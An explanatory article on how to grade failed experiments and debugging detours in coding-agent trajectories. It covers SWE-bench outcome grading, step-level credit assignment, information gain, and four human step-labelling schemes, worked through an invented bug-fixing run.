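# Grading failed experiments and debugging detours in coding and research agent trajectories

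## What a detour is and why grading only the result ignores it

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. A user gives it a bug report and a copy of a software project, and the agent works alone until it submits a fix. Research agents work in much the same way but run experiments instead of fixing bugs. Both usually take some steps that fail, such as a broken test run, a wrong edit or an experiment that shows nothing. Some of these failures help the agent find the answer, while others only use up time and computing power. The difference matters to anyone who compares agents or trains new models on the records of old runs, but the most common way of grading agents ignores it.

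### How a coding agent works

The model works in a loop. It writes some reasoning and specifies an action, a program carries out the action, and the model uses the output to choose the next one. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the Claude Code documentation, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source, and reruns the tests, which pass. Even this simple session opens with a failing command, and the agent was right to run it because the failures showed what to fix.

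*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a published recipe for training such agents, sorts their actions into navigating the project, working on files, and executing commands such as a test suite. A *step* is one action and its result. A *trajectory*, or run, is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results on one task. The run ends when the agent issues a "submit" action or reaches a step limit. Tools divide runs into different units, which matters when comparing run lengths. One "turn" in Anthropic's example contains both an edit and a test run, which are two steps by this definition.

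A *detour* is a step or group of steps whose direct product the agent later undoes, drops or replaces. Calling a step a detour doesn't mean it was a mistake, since it may have been the quickest way to find the bug.

### How tests grade the result

Most grading of coding agents follows *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task starts from a change, accepted by the project's maintainers, that resolved a reported issue and also touched the project's tests. The researchers ran those tests before and after the human fix. Tests that failed before it and passed after it are *fail-to-pass* tests, which check that the bug is gone. Tests that passed both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that the fix broke nothing else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

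The agent receives the issue and the old code. When it submits, the grader takes only its *patch*, the list of differences between the original files and the final ones. The grader then checks out a fresh copy of the old code, installs it, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs everything. Song and colleagues write the rule as

$$\text{Resolved}(\hat p) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{u \in U} V(C', u) = |U|\Big]$$

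where $\hat p$ is the patch, $C'$ is the code after the patch, $U$ is the set of all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and $V$ is 1 for a test that passes and 0 otherwise. The task counts as resolved if every test passes. A patch that passes all but one scores the same as no patch at all.

The rule is still used, and not only for the original task set. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, defines success this way and lists successors to that set, including versions for other programming languages and SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, which the SWE-bench website describes as 500 tasks whose wording and tests human annotators checked. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, also gives no credit for intermediate actions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) chose it for their study of failed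 runs, *Failure as a Process*, partly because this grading had left those actions unexamined.

### An invented run

Suppose a Python library loses the time zone when it saves a date and loads it again. The file parser.py turns text into dates, and serializer.py turns dates into text. The bug is in serializer.py, but the agent suspects parser.py first. The grader uses 2 fail-to-pass tests that the agent cannot see. It also uses the project's 100 existing pass-to-pass tests, which the agent can run. The last two columns show how many tests of each kind would pass if the grader stopped the run at that point.

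| Step | Action | Result | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for time-zone handling | A list of hits, serializer.py among them | 0 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| 2 | Read parser.py | The file's contents | 0 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| 3 | Write and run a script that reproduces the bug | The script fails: the time zone is missing | 0 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| 4 | Patch parser.py | The edit goes through, but the patch is wrong | 0 of 2 | 95 of 100 |
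| 5 | Run the project's tests and the script | The script, the target of the fix, still fails; 5 other tests break; the traceback leads to serializer.py | 0 of 2 | 95 of 100 |
| 6 | Revert the patch | parser.py is back in its original state | 0 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| 7 | Rerun the same script, unchanged | The script fails exactly as in step 3 | 0 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| 8 | Read serializer.py | The file's contents | 0 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
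| 9 | Patch serializer.py | The patch is correct | 2 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| 10 | Run the project's tests and the script | Everything passes | 2 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| 11 | Submit | The run ends | 2 of 2 | 100 of 100 |

Three commands in this run ended in an error, at steps 3, 5 and 7, and they have little in common.

The agent wrote the script in step 3 to see it fail. A pass would have meant that the script did not reproduce the bug. Such scripts are common. In the failed runs that *SWE-Next* (2026) collected while building training tasks, agents ran a reproduction script in 67.2% and at least one test command in 86.0%. A grader that subtracts a point for every error would penalize agents for working carefully.

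The test run in step 5 is an *informative failure*, a failed step whose result gives the agent good reason to change what it does next. It rules out the patch and produces a traceback that leads to the right file. The rerun in step 7 is a *wasted action*, a step that neither advances the work nor gives the agent information it could not already have. The script was bound to fail again because the revert had restored the code to its state in step 3. The rerun is also a *blind retry*, a repeat of a failed action that uses no information from the failure.

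The agent's actual mistake, the wrong patch in step 4, does not appear among the errors because the editing tool reported success. The revert in step 6 also ran without error. It discarded the agent's only edit so far, but it was a good step because it repaired five broken tests. Steps 4 to 6 make up the detour. It is less clear whether the detour was worthwhile. The search in step 1 had already listed serializer.py, so perhaps the agent should have opened that file before patching anything. Deciding this requires a way to measure the value of a failed step.

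A research agent takes the same kind of detour when it adds a new data augmentation to an image classifier's training, trains for an hour, finds no gain over the baseline and drops the idea. The final model contains no trace of the experiment, even if the null result led the agent to something better.

### What the detour costs

Under the SWE-bench rule, the invented run scores 1, and so does a run that goes straight from the search to serializer.py, patches it, tests it and submits. The revert in step 6 undoes the edit in step 4, so both runs can submit identical patches. No change to the tests could distinguish them, because the grader receives no record of the detour.

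Finer categories of result do not help much. Jimenez and colleagues also sort patches into six outcomes according to which tests pass. If the agent had submitted right after step 5, the outcome would have been a "Regression", because the bug was still there and the patch broke working code. Right after step 6, it would have been a "No-Op", a patch that changes no test result. These labels describe a failed patch in more detail than a zero does, but they don't cover the steps that led to it.

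A detour uses up only the run's budget of turns. Song and colleagues allow 150 turns per run, far more than the invented run uses. If the limit were 10 steps, the run would stop after the successful tests in step 10, with a correct fix in place but not submitted. In training, Song and colleagues automatically submit the current code in such a case and halve the reward, so the run would earn 0.5. Without the pointless rerun in step 7, the agent would have submitted at step 10 and earned 1. With a limit of 11 or more, the rerun does not affect the reward. A step limit also counts the rerun, which located nothing, the same as the test run that located the bug.

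Running out of budget is a problem in training. Song and colleagues introduced the automatic submission because about 20% of runs early in training hit a limit, often after repeatedly writing and changing tests. About 24.3% of those cut-off runs already contained a working fix. The problem may not arise in everyday use, since Anthropic's tools set no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one.

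Real pairs of runs differ at least as much as the invented ones. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents on the same task from the pytest project. One reached a fix in 10 steps with no failed actions, and the other took 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. The benchmark records both as resolved. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, found that agents with nearly equal success rates can work in reproducibly different ways, so such differences are not only luck on single tasks.

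*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", meaning runs with blind retries, cycles of breaking and repairing code, missing checks or steps done out of order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The 10.7% figure depends on the scoring formula and its cutoff, though the spread between models is harder to attribute to those choices. The formula favours runs that resemble other passing runs and deducts points for backtracking, so it could penalise useful detours as well as useless ones.

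Counting failures would not fix a grade based only on the result, because a run with a string of failures can end in either a pass or a fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes two 32-step runs on the same task from the astropy project, both with a string of failed patches. One agent explored the code first and eventually got a test to pass. The other patched the code in its first step and never recovered. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from developers' real sessions, reports a smaller case in which an agent had to stop an error message from leaking login tokens. The agent's first edit failed, but it reread the file, changed its plan and completed the task. Across repeated attempts at that task, 18 runs passed and 26 failed, so the run that recovered from a failed edit did better than most.

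### Training on the result alone

The same blindness carries over into training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. With an *outcome reward*, a score that depends only on the final result, an attempt $i$ earns $R_i = 1$ if all tests pass and 0 if not. Song and colleagues then compute one number for the whole attempt, its *advantage*, by comparing it with the other attempts at the same task:

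$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts, which is 4 in their training. Suppose the invented run and one other attempt pass while two fail. The invented run's advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each of its 11 steps receives it, including the wrong patch and the pointless rerun. Each failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. If one of them opened serializer.py early, found the bug and then got a detail of the fix wrong, training discourages the good search as strongly as the mistake. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula in *SWE-MILE* and make the same complaint.

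*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on how to divide credit within a run, traces the problem to the most common training methods. GRPO, the group-comparison method described above, and the older REINFORCE both give every token of a run the same credit. PPO is an exception because it trains a second model to estimate, at each point, how well the run is likely to end, but that estimate is hard to get right for long runs.

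Over enough runs, the errors from equal credit partly cancel out. A rerun that never affects the outcome turns up in both passing and failing attempts, so its rewards and penalties average out to zero. Training therefore does not remove the habit unless a budget limit makes reruns lower the chance of passing. The averaging is also slow. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is roughly 100 times worse than in a one-turn task.

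Training by imitation lacks even this correction. Song and colleagues, like many others, begin by training the model to copy only the runs that passed. If the invented run gets through their other filters, the model learns to copy step 7 along with the rest.

### What a process reward and a judge add

A *process reward* is a score for individual steps, or for how the agent conducted the run. Cui and colleagues compute theirs largely from the tests. While the agent works, they apply each of its edits to a second copy of the project and run the grader's tests there after every edit. In the invented run, the wrong patch would lose credit as soon as it broke five tests, the revert would restore that credit, and the correct patch would gain credit for fixing two tests. No one has to judge any step. But the test run in step 5 and the rerun in step 7 don't change the code, so the change in test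 results is zero for both, and that measure alone does not distinguish the most useful failure in the run from the useless one.

A *judge*, a language model asked to label or score a trajectory or its steps, can use evidence that the tests leave out. For example, it can read the traceback in step 5 and check whether the agent then went to the file it named. *AgentLens* (2026), a different paper from the Lucky Passes study of the same title, has judges review each run on five dimensions and cite evidence from the trajectory for each score. One dimension covers only the end result, and another covers tool use, including recovery from errors and whether calls were efficient or futile. A run can therefore score high on its result and low on its conduct, or the reverse. However, these scores are a model's opinion. Cui and colleagues avoid judges because their estimates are not based on a verifiable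 change in the code, and because each judgment adds computation and delay to training.

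## How to tell an informative failure from a wasted action

To tell the useful test run from the pointless rerun in the invented example, a grader needs to measure what a failed step did for the agent. The grader could look at how the step changed the agent's chance of success or its uncertainty about the cause of the bug. Both measures are useful, but they mislead a grader who applies them carelessly.

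### The value of a history

A *history* $h$ is the run so far: the task, the agent's actions and their results. Its *value*, $V(h)$, is the probability that the agent eventually succeeds from there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define it as

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ \text{budget } B - t\,]$$

where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps, $Y$ is 1 if the final patch passes the task's tests, $\pi$ is the agent, and $B$ is the number of steps allowed. At the start of a run, $V$ is the agent's pass rate on the task. At the end it is 1 or 0.

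The value $V$ depends on the step budget, which limits its use for spotting waste. A pointless rerun lowers $V$ noticeably only when the step limit is tight. A grader meant to account for time and compute must therefore measure them separately.

### Information gain

Suppose a bug has four possible causes, and the evidence so far gives cause A a probability of 0.4, B 0.3, C 0.2 and D 0.1. Exactly one is real, and a patch works only if it targets that one. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

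$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one cause is certain and 2 bits when all four are equally likely. Here it is 1.85 bits.

The agent patches cause A and the test still fails, which rules out A. The probabilities of the other three causes keep their proportions, so B rises to 0.5, C to 0.33 and D to 0.17. Entropy falls to 1.46 bits. The *information gain*, the drop in uncertainty about the cause, is 0.39 bits.

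Now the agent reruns the same test on the same code. If the test is deterministic, it fails again whether the cause is B, C or D. The probabilities don't change, so the gain is zero.

Rerunning a failed test can be informative if the test is flaky, meaning it sometimes fails for unrelated reasons. Suppose the test always fails on a wrong patch but also fails half the time on a correct one. The first failure then lowers A only from 0.4 to 0.25. A rerun has a one in eight chance of passing, which would confirm the patch, and a second failure would lower A to 0.14. On average, the rerun gains 0.29 bits of information. It is worth doing if the test takes ten seconds, but perhaps not if it takes an hour.

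So a repeated command is not necessarily wasted. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which describes a way to build training data for tool-using agents, judges repeats by the same test of whether they change the information or state that later decisions depend on. Rereading a file after it has changed can pass this test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives the example of a Git command that fails once and works on the second try, after which the agent continues working on the bug.

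An informative failure can raise entropy. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.85 to one cause and 0.05 to each of three others, which gives 0.85 bits of uncertainty. If a test rules out the most likely cause, three equally likely causes remain and uncertainty rises to 1.58 bits, even though the agent has learned something important. The *expected* gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty averaged over the possible results before the test, is never negative. In the four-cause example where the patch for A has a 0.4 chance of passing, a pass leaves no uncertainty and a failure, with a 0.6 chance, leaves 1.46 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits, so the expected gain is 0.97 bits.

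### Separating the choice from the luck

Scoring each step by how much it changes $V$ is a shortcut that can mislead. Suppose the agent faces the original four causes and has two test runs left. It can use each run to test a new patch or repeat an old test, and it succeeds if a patch passes. Its best plan is to try A and then B, so $V$ is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

If the patch for A fails, one test run remains and the best option is B, with a 0.5 chance of success. $V$ has dropped by 0.2, even though no other choice offered better odds. If the agent instead repeats a test whose result it already has, it still has four suspects but only one test run, and $V$ drops to 0.4. A grader that treats every drop in $V$ as a mistake marks down both steps.

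The remedy is to work out the expected value after the agent has chosen but before the result is in. Call this $Q(h,a)$ for action $a$. With $h'$ as the history after the result, the change in value splits in two:

$$V(h') - V(h) = \underbrace{Q(h,a) - V(h)}_{\text{choice}} + \underbrace{V(h') - Q(h,a)}_{\text{luck}}$$

For the patch on A, $Q$ is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Choosing this patch didn't lower the expected value, so the whole drop was due to bad luck.

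| Step and result | V before | Q | V after | Choice | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, test fails | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Patch A, test passes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Patch D, test fails | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Patch D, test passes | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.20 | +0.50 |
| Repeat an old test | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 |

The shortcut also gives too much credit to lucky successes. An attempt on D is a poor choice because it is unlikely to pass, but if it does pass, it raises $V$ by 0.3, as much as a successful patch on A.

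The split between skill and luck comes from reinforcement learning. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that the total reward of a run equals the average reward from its starting point, plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effects of chance events (luck). *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, such as a coding agent that has opened only some of the files. In both settings, the luck term averages to zero. For the patch on A, the gain and loss from luck cancel because 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.6 × 0.20.

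The table assumes that the agent plays as well as possible from each point, so no choice can score above zero. Shen and colleagues instead define $V$ by how the agent actually behaves. If an agent wasted its first test run half the time and otherwise played perfectly, its $V$ would start at 0.55. Patching A would then score +0.15 and the repeat −0.15. A choice that scores zero is typical for this agent but may not be good.

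### Measuring value on real bugs

For a real bug, the grader doesn't know the four probabilities, so Shen and colleagues estimate $V$ by experiment. They rebuild the environment as it stood after a given step, restart the agent from there many times with the remaining budget, and count the successes. They did this for failed runs of two open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified tasks, 47 from the stronger model and 60 from the weaker. Each run of the stronger model took 331 restarts on average. They discarded about a quarter of the runs they tried to rebuild because the output didn't match the original record.

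Visible failures revealed little about where a run went wrong. For the stronger model, the largest drop in $V$ typically came about 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the first edit. The step responsible was usually a read. In one matplotlib task, a file search turned the agent towards the wrong class before any error messages appeared. Restarts from before the search succeeded 9 times in 32, and restarts from after it succeeded 0 times in 32.

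A drop can partly reflect lost time. Shen and colleagues checked this by restarting ten of the stronger model's runs with the full budget. In six of them, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its old position. With the weaker model, which often ran out of steps, the largest drop moved later in all ten runs. A grader that uses these curves should check whether the agent went wrong or only had less budget left.

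They also asked four OpenAI models to read the stronger model's failed runs and mark the first mistake. At 107 of the 162 steps the judges marked, the measured value did not fall. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it may seem, because each measurement used as few as 16 restarts on either side of the step, so noise could easily hide a real drop of 0.1. A mistake that the agent can still repair also may not lower $V$ much. But the result does show that a judge's "first mistake" is a poor guide to where the agent's chances dropped sharply.

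A less obvious limitation of restarting is that every restart faces the real bug, whereas the 0.7 in the example is an average over four possible bugs. If an agent always tries the most likely cause first and the real cause is B, its restarts succeed every time, both before and after the failed patch on A. If the real cause is C, they never succeed. In both cases, the curve stays flat at the failed patch. The measured pass rates are consistent with this, since the stronger model passed all eight of its initial attempts on 77 of 150 tasks and failed all eight on another 28.

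A restart curve therefore reflects information about the bug that the agent did not have. It shows where this agent lost the task, but not whether a wrong guess was sensible or careless.

### Foresight and hindsight

*Foresight grading* judges a step by what the agent knew when choosing it, as in the "choice" column of the table. *Hindsight grading* judges it by what later turned out to be true or useful. A judge who has seen the correct fix and marks the patch on A as a mistake is grading in hindsight.

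The argument for foresight is that a good decision can have a bad result. Zhang separates three situations that look alike afterwards: the agent had enough information and chose badly, it lacked information that no available action could have supplied, or it rightly sought information and the immediate result was negative. According to Zhang's survey, most methods of dividing credit within a run don't distinguish between them. This matters in training because a grader that penalizes failed tests without giving matching credit for successful ones discourages the agent from running any test that might fail, including the ones it most needs to run.

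Hindsight grading has practical advantages, though. Foresight grading depends on what the agent believed at the time, and the log records that only partially at best. The grader has to infer the rest, and a generous enough grader can defend almost any step. Hindsight grading can use firmer evidence, such as the final fix and the test results. Luck can distort the grade from a single run, but over many runs that pass through the same decision it averages out, and the average change in $V$ approaches the quality of the choice.

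Some decisions don't require judging whether the agent was careless or unlucky. Whether to abandon a run, for example, depends only on its current prospects. Shen and colleagues made 240 fresh starts at points where their curves favoured starting over, and 39% succeeded, against an estimated 26% for continuing.

Foresight is the better standard for judging or rewarding a decision, while hindsight is better for finding where a run went wrong. A judge can approximate foresight by reading the history only up to the step in question, without seeing that step's result.

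### Rewarding information during training

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, turn information gain into a training reward. Their method, IGPO, trains agents that answer factual questions by searching the web over several turns. The trainer already has the correct answer. After each turn, it computes how probable that answer would be if the model had to respond immediately, and rewards the turn for the increase:

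$$p_t = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid q,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{<j})\Big), \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the correct answer, $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is the run up to turn $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. Averaging over the tokens keeps long answers from scoring low just because of their length. The final turn receives an ordinary outcome reward based on how well the agent's answer matches the correct one.

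Their best results use the change in $\log p_t$ instead, and *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes the method the same way. A rise in $p_t$ from 0.01 to 0.02 then earns as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, so early progress counts for more.

Zhang's survey gives a different formula for IGPO:

$$c_t = \log P(\text{success} \mid h_{1:t}) - \log P(\text{success} \mid h_{1:t-1})$$

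The survey also says that a learned verifier or the language model itself estimates the probability of success. The original has no such verifier and tracks the probability of the known answer instead. This difference can reverse the sign of the reward, so a reward built from the survey's version can penalize an informative failure that the original rewards. In the example with two test runs left, the failed patch on A lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5, so the survey's formula gives −0.49 bits. The analogue of the original formula tracks the probability of the real cause. If the cause is B, that probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which gives a reward of +0.74 bits. The reward is the same if the cause is C or D. For the pointless repeat, the survey's formula gives −0.81 bits and the original gives zero.

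IGPO worked well in the setting it was designed for. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2 with IGPO and 51.9 with GRPO, the group-comparison method, which used only the outcome reward. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 48.9 with IGPO and 32.3 with GRPO. With only the information reward, the two models averaged 53.5 and 34.6, so most of the improvement came from combining the two rewards.

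But the reward grades in hindsight, because it uses an answer the agent does not have. One training question asks for the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. The agent first searched for the noblewoman and found nothing about her mother, which received a reward of −0.39. Its second search found the mother's name (+0.45), and its third found her birthday (+0.78). Wang and colleagues call the first search erroneous, but it was a reasonable place to start. Each turn also receives credit for all later rewards, which softens the penalty. Including the reward of 1 for the correct final answer, the first search totals 1.84 before the method rescales the rewards.

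The need for a reference answer is a bigger obstacle for coding. For the question "Who is the author of Childhood?", the reference answer was Leo Tolstoy. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote a different book with that title, and the turn earned −0.81. Most bugs have many acceptable fixes, so a reward for the likelihood of one reference patch would often penalize acceptable fixes. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses information gain to decide which partly finished searches to continue, also needs a reference answer.

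*InfoPO* (2026) measures information without a reference answer. It compares the agent's next action with what the agent would do if the latest feedback were hidden, and rewards turns whose feedback changes that action. This is close to measuring whether the agent used a failure. However, a misleading error message also changes the next action, so a large effect is not always good. InfoPO combines this reward with the outcome reward to keep it tied to the task.

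### Questions to ask of a failed step

A grader who lacks exact probabilities can still ask five questions. All but the fourth are about what the agent could have known beforehand, so they suit foresight grading.

1. Could the result have come out otherwise? If every remaining explanation predicts the same failure, the step cannot separate them. A deterministic test on unchanged code fails this question, while a flaky test or an unreliable network call may pass it.

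2. Did the agent already have the answer? A similar error earlier in the log does not settle this. *Knowing When to Stop* distinguishes the first sign of a problem from sufficient evidence of it. An import error shows that a package is missing, but only a failed installation or download shows that the agent cannot get it. The failed installation is therefore informative, although it follows an error about the same package.

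3. Did the result bear on a live hypothesis? A step can produce a new and unpredictable error that has nothing to do with any cause still under consideration. A style checker's complaints about a file unrelated to the bug are an example.

4. Did the agent's next action use the result? Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs showed visible error signals at similar rates, and concluded that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on receiving one. Repairing the wrong problem occurred in 24% of failed runs but accounted for 39% of all wasted execution. If the agent ignores a useful traceback, the fault lies with the action that follows, and the grader should not mark down the test that produced it. Some results also become useful only several steps later.

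5. Was there a cheaper way to learn it? In the four-cause example, suppose one line of logging could show whether the cause is A or D on the one hand, or B or C on the other. That would gain 1 bit, slightly more than the 0.97 expected from patching A. If it did not use up a test run, the agent would have two suspects left and two test runs to check them, and success would be certain. The patch on A was the best choice only as long as no such check was available. In the invented run one was: serializer.py was already in the search results, and reading it would have taken a single step. The failed patch was informative, but the agent could probably have learned the same thing for less.

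## Labelling steps by hand: four rules that disagree about the same detour

Questions like these help a grader only after someone turns them into written instructions and people apply them to real runs. Four research groups did this in 2026, and their instructions differ on detours. The wrong patch in the invented run would count against the agent under some of them but not others.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) labels the runs of coding agents and releases them as CodeTraceBench. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels runs of agents that research questions, call software functions and serve customers. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies failed runs of agents that use external tools such as search engines. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds CUAStepBench from runs of computer-use agents,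 which operate ordinary applications by reading screenshots and clicking. Only CodeTraceBench contains bug fixes, so the other three rules need some interpretation before they fit a coding run.

| Dataset | Labelled data | Who labelled | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTraceBench | 3,326 runs | The researchers themselves | Kappa 0.73, for the step that set off a failure |
| AgentProcessBench | 1,000 runs, 8,509 steps | Two trained experts per run | 89.1% of steps, kappa 0.77 |
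| Yeh and colleagues | 88 failed runs, about 640 steps | The researchers themselves | No figure; they discussed unclear cases until they agreed |
| CUAStepBench | 278 runs, 5,634 steps | One annotator, who checked every label twice; two people reviewed suspicious cases | No figure for steps |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 0.73 for CodeTraceBench comes from a random 15% of the runs. It doesn't cover the labels for detours in successful runs, so nobody knows how consistently people apply those. In one place, Li and colleagues also give the number of labelled runs as 4,354, which apparently refers to a larger pool from which they selected the benchmark.

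The AgentProcessBench annotators could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, 84.1% of their labels matched the originals.

### Steps that the agent takes back

CodeTraceBench annotators see the task, the reference solution and all the runs on that task, and they can enter the agent's environment to check doubtful cases. In a successful run, they look for two kinds of step that did not contribute. A *redundant* step, such as rereading a file, adds nothing to earlier steps. A *trial-and-error* step is one that the agent later reverts or replaces, such as a wrong patch that the correct fix overwrites. This rule favors direct solutions, since a careful experiment gets the same label as a careless guess if the agent undoes both.

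In a failed run, the annotators work backwards from the failing test, tracing each error to the decision that led to it, until they reach the earliest such decision, the *error-critical step*. They label an ambiguous step, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect. This default avoids delays, but it affects exploratory steps most because they are often ambiguous. Under the guidelines, a setup step that fails for an outside reason, such as a network timeout, counts as incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the failure.

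CUAStepBench uses almost the opposite rule. Annotators mark a step as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong output. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it, and so does a step that misses a warning if the agent later makes up for it. Only about 500 of the 5,634 steps are labelled as errors. Under this rule, an agent can take long detours without penalty as long as it leaves things in good order at the end.

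Yeh and colleagues combine a foresight test with a hindsight test. A step contributes to a failure if it was wrong given the run up to that point, and if the agent never corrected the error and it helped cause the failure. A step must pass both tests, so annotators mark few, an average of 1.56 per failed run of about seven steps. The rule doesn't require proof that a better step would have saved the run, because several mistakes can together cause a failure and annotators can't replay the run to check.

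### Failed searches, repeats and the steps after an error

An agent looking for information often tries several search phrases before one works. Yeh and colleagues treat this as normal exploration and don't mark a failed search or a reworded second try. If the agent repeats the same query and keeps getting the same unsuccessful result, they mark every attempt after the first. This comes close to separating informative failures from blind retries, though the instruction is only about searches.

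AgentProcessBench labels each step +1, 0 or −1. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes supplying information that reduces uncertainty and correcting an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it contains a factual error, misreads a tool's output or repeats a failed action without a real change of strategy. Fan and colleagues introduced the 0 so that agents would not lose points for necessary trial and error. Annotators gave it to between 2.6% and 10.2% of steps, depending on the type of task and whether the run succeeded.

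Every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task. This stops an agent from earning credit for competent work that builds on the mistake. But a test that exposes a wrong patch also depends on that patch, so the rule can penalize the step that starts the recovery.

Spreading the label also means that an agent that gives up soon after a mistake gets fewer −1 labels than one that keeps trying. Fan and colleagues saw this with the smallest model whose runs they labelled. It had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks.

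They also tested whether the spreading rule helps choose among eight attempts at the same question. A model labelled the steps of each attempt, and its labels helped decide which attempt to keep. Without the spreading rule, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode. All these percentages match whole numbers out of 53, which suggests the test had 53 questions. The Gemini difference would then be three questions and the ordinary DeepSeek difference two, so most of the support for the rule comes from DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode.

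### The invented run under each rule

The table applies the four rules to steps 3 to 7 of the invented run. Yeh and colleagues label only failed runs, so their column assumes the run later failed for some other reason. "Open" means the written instructions allow more than one label.

| Step | CodeTraceBench | AgentProcessBench | Yeh and colleagues | CUAStepBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Script reproduces the bug | No mark | +1 | No mark | Correct |
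| 4. Wrong patch to parser.py | Trial-and-error | Open: 0 or −1 | No mark, because the agent corrects it | Correct, because the agent undoes it |
| 5. Tests fail, traceback leads to serializer.py | Open: no mark, or trial-and-error together with the patch | Open: +1, or −1 if step 4 got −1 | No mark | Correct |
| 6. Revert | Open: no mark, or trial-and-error together with the patch | +1 | No mark | Correct |
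| 7. Unchanged rerun of the script | Redundant | −1 | Open: a mark only if it helped cause the failure | Open: harmless, but a pure repeat |

The reproduction script is the only step that an annotator could not mark down under any of the rules. For the wrong patch, an AgentProcessBench annotator has to decide whether the agent's guess was reasonable. The agent had read parser.py and reproduced the bug, which supports a 0. But it had also ignored serializer.py, which was in its search results, and the patch broke five working tests, which supports a −1. The decision also affects step 5, the test run that located the bug. If the patch gets −1, so does step 5, and the most useful failure in the trajectory gets the same label as the blind retry in step 7.

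Step 7 is correct by the human criterion in CUAStepBench, because the rerun harms nothing and no later step uses a wrong result from it. Wan and colleagues have model judges sort steps into nine classes, however, and one of these, "meaningless", is for repeated actions whose identical result the agent has already seen. They count that class as an error when they score the judges. They describe the match between the classes and the human criterion as approximate, and here a judge that correctly spots the rerun could lose points for it.

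Under Yeh and colleagues' rule, the rerun's label depends on how the run ends. With a 10-step limit and no automatic submission, the rerun would stop the agent from submitting its correct fix, so an annotator could reasonably mark the rerun.

### What CodeTracer found

Li and colleagues divided the steps in their coding runs into correct changes, useful exploration and ineffective steps. Ineffective steps made up 22% of the total in solved runs and 40% in unsolved ones, while correct changes made up 30% and 21%. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often find the right evidence but fail to turn it into correct changes. The figures support this only weakly. If the three shares add up to 100%, useful exploration was also nine points lower in unsolved runs, at 39% compared with 48%, although this is a smaller relative drop than the one in correct changes. The annotators also followed different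 instructions for solved and unsolved runs, which could explain part of the gap in ineffective steps.

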